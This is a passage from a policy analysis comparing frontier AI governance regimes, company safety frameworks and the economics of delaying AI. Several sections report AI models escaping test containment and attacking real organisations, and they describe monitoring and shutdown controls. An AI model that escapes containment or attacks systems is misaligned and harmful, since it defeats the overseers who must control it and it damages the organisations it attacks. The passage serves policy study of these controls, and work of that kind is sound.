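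The American and Chinese rules do not depend on each other. The nearest thing to a connection is a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei mentions as a recent step by the White House.

### Company safety frameworks

The companies' own frameworks are the only rules that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and attach conditions to them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal safety group recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee.

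The Critical level was first tested in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached it for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The rating required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's new monitoring added 20% to computing during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

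On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed going further by requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence that the nuclear and aviation industries use, but OpenAI still called that standard an "aspirational north star".

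The 18 November revision put some of this into practice. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training takes place without internet access and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

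These controls are aimed directly at the failures of the summer. They apply earlier in a model's life than anything in the state laws, but OpenAI's managers can still rewrite them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI dismantled the team responsible for judging its thresholds, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If outsiders cannot tell whether the team exists, it will be even harder for them to judge how well it works.

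OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's first embedded outside evaluators, with protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its own safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's framework also covers internal risks, though how long the company would wait now depends partly on its rivals.

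### How the rules compare

| Rules | What do they limit? | What triggers them? | Who decides? | Who checks? | What lifts them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nothing directly; companies promise controls and audits | Training or deploying frontier models | The company | Its auditor and board committee | The company can walk away |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, with no cap on ability | 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | The company first, then the Commission | The AI Office | Fixing the fault, or proof that the model poses no systemic risk |
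| SB 53 | Departures from the company's published framework | 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | The company | California's attorney general and emergency office | A change to the framework or the law |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | The company | New York's new oversight office and attorney general | A change to the framework or the law |
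| China's Interim Measures | Content and conduct of public services | Offering the public a service that could influence opinion | The internet regulator | The internet regulator | Completed assessment and registration |
| Company frameworks | Release and, at some levels, development or internal use | Capability thresholds | The company's leaders | Its own staff and some invited outsiders | Safeguards that the company considers sufficient |

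The next table shows who could stop a model at each stage without the developer's consent.

| Rules | Before or during training | Before internal use | At or after release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | Disputed | The Commission | Up to 3% of yearly sales or €15 million |
| SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody, though the state receives risk summaries | Nobody, unless a court enforces the company's own promise | Up to $1 million per violation |
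| RAISE Act | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, unless a court enforces the company's own promise | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's Interim Measures | Nobody | Nobody | The internet regulator | Fines and suspension |
| Company frameworks | Only the company | Only the company | Only the company | None of their own |

### The European inquiries

The EU may soon settle the disputed entries. Its inquiries concern the attack on Hugging Face and a separate case in which Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the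 EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

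Some lawyers think the AI Act does not apply at all, because Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market, and both escapes happened during testing. The preamble also suggests that purely internal use does not normally count as putting a model on the market. The exemption has a reasonable purpose, which is to let scientists try out ideas without first satisfying a regulator.

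The people who spoke to Bloomberg think the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports this view, since it requires developers to reduce systemic risks that arise from "development" as well as from sale and use. The word "development" would mean very little if the exemption covered everything before release. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its main pretraining run. On this reading, a company that sells a model in Europe is responsible for how it developed that model.

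This argument is convincing for models that go on sale, but it fails for a model that a company never sells. A developer could keep its most dangerous model for internal research and offer Europeans only weaker ones. Another provision removes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it probably doesn't cover agents that attack a real company. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these attacks.

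Timing could also complicate enforcement. The duties already applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the Commission could not issue fines until August. The companies could argue that it cannot fine them for what they did before then. Even so, the Commission could examine how they now contain their models.

### The case for letting the rules mature

Most of these rules have hardly started to apply. The Commission has had its powers for four months, the RAISE Act is not yet in force, and the first deadlines under the Accord have not arrived. No auditor has written a report yet, so it is too early to call the rules a failure. Binding powers have also shown some early benefit in the European inquiries, where the AI Office could insist on answers after it found the voluntary documents inadequate.

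Those who favor waiting to legislate can also cite how the frameworks have worked so far. OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though the rating made the model more expensive to develop and release, and it rewrote its training rules within months of the attacks. Legislators would have taken much longer and might have fixed the wrong thing. California's compute threshold was out of date within a year. The Accord's signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn their measures into law, and a year of audits would help legislators judge which ones work.

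This is a good reason not to copy the Accord into law immediately. But the argument for waiting depends on nothing irreversible happening while the rules mature, and on companies continuing to keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive. So far, the companies themselves have made the decisions to hold back under these frameworks.

### What the rules leave free

None of the existing rules limits how fast a company may improve its models, as long as its paperwork and safeguards are in order. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Limiting the pace would require something like the waiting period or capability thresholds in Amodei's principles for federal legislation.

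Internal use is almost as unrestricted. Suppose a company trains a new model every 30 days, uses each one to design the next, and releases none of them. China's registration rules would not apply. The EU would have to overcome the research exemption. In California, the company would have to follow its own framework and send the state a summary every three months, but it could train three new models between summaries. Under the Accord, an auditor would check the company's controls but could not make it wait. Amodei wants to slow down this kind of recursive self-improvement, but the main protection against it is the company's own judgement.

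The rules are also poorly connected. An auditor hired under the Accord has no duty to tell the AI Office what it finds, and a warning in a Californian risk summary does not trigger a federal test. Each body could know something worrying while none had both all the information and the power to act. These missing links are the best reason to call the rules parts of a framework rather than a whole one. Most of them would still be useful in a stronger framework, particularly the AI Office's powers and the new auditors.

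### Signs that the rules are enough

The clearest sign that existing rules amount to a framework would be a regulator or auditor delaying a model against its developer's wishes. The American government came close in June 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5, a model already on sale. But the government used a law meant for foreign trade and applied no published threshold, so the case is evidence of its power rather than of how well the safety rules work.

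A better test would be whether a company delays a launch after an auditor under the Accord finds a serious weakness, even as a rival goes ahead. If the Commission penalised a company for careless testing and the EU's courts upheld the decision, the Act would clearly cover internal research. If the courts overturned it, internal research would fall outside the strongest existing law. Faster disclosure would be a smaller but useful sign. Australia's government waited three months to hear about the breach of its Medicare portal, and the next victim should hear within days.

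If no such delay has occurred by the end of 2027, the record will be harder to interpret. Companies may have fixed their models early because they expected an auditor to object, or the auditors may have been too weak to object to anything. Auditors could make clear which happened by recording every serious problem they find, when the company fixed it, and whether the model's launch date moved as a result.

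## What limits would cost and who would hold the power

If an auditor holds back a model, patients may wait longer for a treatment that the model would have helped find. Whoever can order such a delay could also misuse that power. Some people who accept that AI is dangerous still oppose containment for one of these reasons.

### The break-even rule

A delay is worth its price if

ΔP × L > B

where ΔP is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, L is what a catastrophe would destroy, and B is the benefit that people give up by waiting.

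Suppose a year's delay would lose 1% of the total value at stake, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. The delay is then worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point, for instance from 10% to below 9%. At the same rate, a 90-day delay would have to cut it by about a quarter of a point.

A long halt has to reduce the danger much more than a short one to be worthwhile. If each year of delay loses 1% of the value that remains, thirty years lose 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. On these figures, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% could not justify a thirty-year halt, because even removing the danger completely would gain only 10 points. If they put the chance at 50%, they could justify the halt if it cut the danger by a little more than half. This is one reason Amodei and MIRI want delays of such different lengths.

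The 1% figure is also open to dispute. It is about right if the benefits of AI would last a century. If they would last a thousand years and every year counts equally, a year's delay reduces them by only 0.1%. For someone who cares only about the next twenty years, the reduction is 5%.

McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence leaves people exposed for longer to other threats that AI might have reduced, such as engineered pathogens. On this argument, delay lowers the total risk only if the danger from AI is high compared with those threats. If they add 0.2 points of risk a year, the year's delay in the example has to cut the risk from AI by 1.2 points.

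### A measured benefit

If limits delayed AI-supported mammography, screening could miss more breast cancers. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Pairs of radiologists without AI detected 73.8%, or 67 fewer per 1,000 women with breast cancer. The AI did not increase false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to the medical news site ecancer.

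A year's delay in adopting the method would therefore mean later diagnoses for many women. The trial doesn't show how many would die as a result. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

None of the proposals to slow frontier models would have delayed this tool, but a law covering everyone who builds or uses medical AI might have.

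A limit on frontier models would mostly delay future discoveries, which are hard to count. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, even a one-year delay would lead to a great many deaths. He can consistently favour slowing down only because he thinks the extra time would greatly reduce the danger.

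### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. It is worth using AI for longer as long as

δ × v < g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000.

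If the risk δ is 1%, the left side is 6% and the right side is 10%, so people should use the AI. If δ is 2%, the left side is 12%, so they should shut it down immediately. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. Experts disagree about the risk by far more than the difference between them.

People who start using the AI should also stop at some point, because a year of life becomes worth more as they get richer. When δ is 1%, they should stop once v reaches 10. The timing depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, and people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have faced a 4% chance of extinction.

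A second version of the model has a single gamble at the start. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth could justify at most a one-in-seven risk, because life today scores 6 on Jones's scale and no amount of money can raise it above 7. The figure in the table is half that because ordinary growth would deliver part of the gain anyway.

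Longer lives change the result because this ceiling does not apply to them. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, so people would be accepting a risk of death from AI in exchange for a lower risk of death from other causes. Caring more about the future can then favour taking the risk. When Jones discounts the future less, the highest acceptable risk in the γ = 2 row rises from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate. If AI brings only infinite wealth, it falls from 7.1% to 3.1%.

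Jones leaves safety research out of the model, but acknowledges that it might be best to wait while researchers reduce the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to include pauses, and a later correction to the code showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because it would also prevent everything later generations might do, so they would accept less risk than the table suggests.

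### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a more permissive conclusion. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, or about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it now is better for life expectancy than never launching it when

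(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This result depends mainly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. Nobody has shown that medicine can stop ageing, and the measured gains from AI so far are closer to those in the Swedish trial. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so average life expectancy is a poor guide to the risks people want to take.

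In his later models, which allow for waiting while safety improves, launching immediately is usually best when the initial risk is low. When the risk is higher, the best delay is typically a few years, and rarely ten or more. The delay is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the danger soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then test the system itself. He therefore often recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's position is fairly close to this, but he thinks current models are already advanced enough for extra time to be valuable.

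The most important limitation is that Bostrom counts only people alive today. He mentions that his earlier work found very long delays can be justified if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. The best launch date varies even among the living, because someone who is old or seriously ill gains more from an early launch than a healthy young person, who can wait longer. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

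In these models, the losses from delay are a strong objection to a halt lasting decades, at least for anyone who gives little weight to future generations. They are a much weaker objection to waiting a few months so researchers can test a dangerous AI model.

### How rules can protect incumbents

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A company can do this by supporting rules that its rivals cannot afford to follow. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, that is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with $40 billion, but 20% for a start-up with $100 million.

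Whether a limit favours the leading AI companies depends on the kind of limit. An expensive licence helps companies that already have one by keeping newcomers out, while a cap on capability mainly restrains the leaders and gives smaller companies time to catch up. A cap could still help the leaders if they used it as cover for agreeing on prices or products, which is part of what Sacks fears when he calls a joint slowdown a cartel.

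Critics on both the left and the right are suspicious of Amodei's motives. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it, as he wrote in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*.

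*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" after Amodei published his five principles for legislation. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) objected that regulators could stop a company from building or using a model internally without having to show that it was an imminent danger. It also questioned his comparison with aircraft and medicines, which governments have decades of experience regulating. Amodei says that developers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models, and the government is unlikely to understand more.

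That is a good reason to doubt that an agency could set precise safety standards soon, but it is also a reason to doubt a company's claim that its own model is safe. Embedded evaluators would at least give the government someone who had seen the evidence and did not depend on the model's sales.

### The leaked draft

In June, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Critics gained firmer grounds for suspicion in October, when Politico obtained a leaked draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers.

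Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

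Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes several other weaknesses. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

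The draft would also have overridden frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The danger was that a weak federal rule would protect the leading companies from stricter ones, which differs from the usual idea of capture, where strict rules keep out competitors. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security and on models that escape containment, but thinks the company's business interests won.

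Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, soon said that the language restricting state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with both points.

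On 7 December Amodei acknowledged mistakes in how the company had produced the draft. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said some congressional offices had asked for the text, his team had gone beyond its task, and he had not read the result. That may be true, but it gives little assurance that his public principles control what the company asks for in private, so legislators should judge Anthropic by the text of the next draft.

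### Surveillance and the power to stop a model

Suleyman fears that a catastrophe could lead frightened governments to build a surveillance state. A containment framework could move a country partway toward such a state even without a catastrophe.

A limit needs more surveillance when more people could break it. Embedded evaluators would watch a few companies, with the staff's knowledge. Location checks on exported chips would reveal where the hardware is, but not what its owner is doing. MIRI's draft treaty would go much further by also letting inspectors question researchers. As training becomes cheaper, more people could break any fixed limit on capability, so a government would have to watch more and more people to enforce it.

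Bostrom lists similar dangers among the ways a pause could go wrong. Enforcing a pause might require "a strong control apparatus" that moved society toward totalitarianism. If the law exempted national security, the most advanced work might move from companies to the armed forces, with less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. The most powerful AI could then be controlled by the institution best able to use force against the public.

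A government could also use licences to reward its friends. The American government has already used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a model. Hashim thinks this experience explains why the company's draft gave courts such a large role. Fear of such misuse is reasonable, even though the draft protected the company far better than it protected the public.

### Concentration without limits

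The cost of building frontier models is already concentrating capability in a few companies, so leaving development to the market does not keep power dispersed. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that nonproliferation would also concentrate capability this way. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion. OpenAI took in $10 billion that quarter and still made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Very few newcomers could find investors for spending or losses on this scale.

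Control within the companies can be even more concentrated. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that a trust elects most of Anthropic's board. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote, so public shareholders have almost no control. The trustees cannot directly hold Anthropic stock, which gives them some independence from its profits, but voters did not choose them and cannot remove them.

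Rivals can overtake an AI company, which is a check on its power that a licensing agency doesn't face. Open-weight models are another check, because they spread older capabilities widely. Both would matter much less if recursive self-improvement gave one company a lasting lead. A cap on capability would then limit both the power the company's owners could gain and the damage their AI could do by accident.

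The choice is therefore partly about which small group decides and who can overrule it. The law can make a government agency answer to courts and elected representatives, while a company's founders may answer only to each other.

### Safeguards against abuse

An exemption for small developers would reduce the advantage that rules give to large ones. California already exempts developers with lower revenue from most of its duties, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. At the prices estimated earlier, a start-up with $100 million from investors and no sales could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations and still be exempt. A better exemption would spare small companies the paperwork but still require a test of any model that might have dangerous abilities. The government could pay for the test.

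Judicial review would let a company challenge a regulator that acted unfairly, but its value depends on whether the model stays in use while the judge decides. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the model would stay in use until the government won its case. By then, the company might have used it to build several more models. The regulator could instead have the power to stop a model at once, with the order lapsing after a few weeks unless a judge extended it. If the regulator was wrong, the company would lose some time, but it would not have to wait years for a hearing.

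Expiry dates would stop a temporary power from becoming permanent just because no one repealed it. In June, two members of Congress proposed overriding state AI laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* likewise proposes a "learning period" that would end after three years, while transparency rules and other provisions would stay in force. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would go further and leave states their full authority until a strong federal law took effect.

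When a ban on state laws expires, the states can regulate again, but when a safety limit expires, its protection ends even if the danger has grown. Congress often fails to act, so it would be safer to let a limit continue for a short fixed period after its expiry date. During that period, an independent body would report on whether the limit's original purpose still applies, and Congress would vote on whether to renew it.

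Public reporting would make the other safeguards easier to use. A regulator could publish every order to delay a model, along with the reasons, the length of the delay and the companies that had lobbied for the rule. It could also estimate both sides of the break-even rule by stating how much it expected the delay to reduce the danger and which benefits it would postpone. The estimates would be rough, but later evidence could show whether the regulator was consistently too cautious or too lenient. Some details would have to stay secret, as they did in METR's report on Anthropic. An independent reviewer with full access should decide which ones, because both the company and the regulator may have mistakes to hide.
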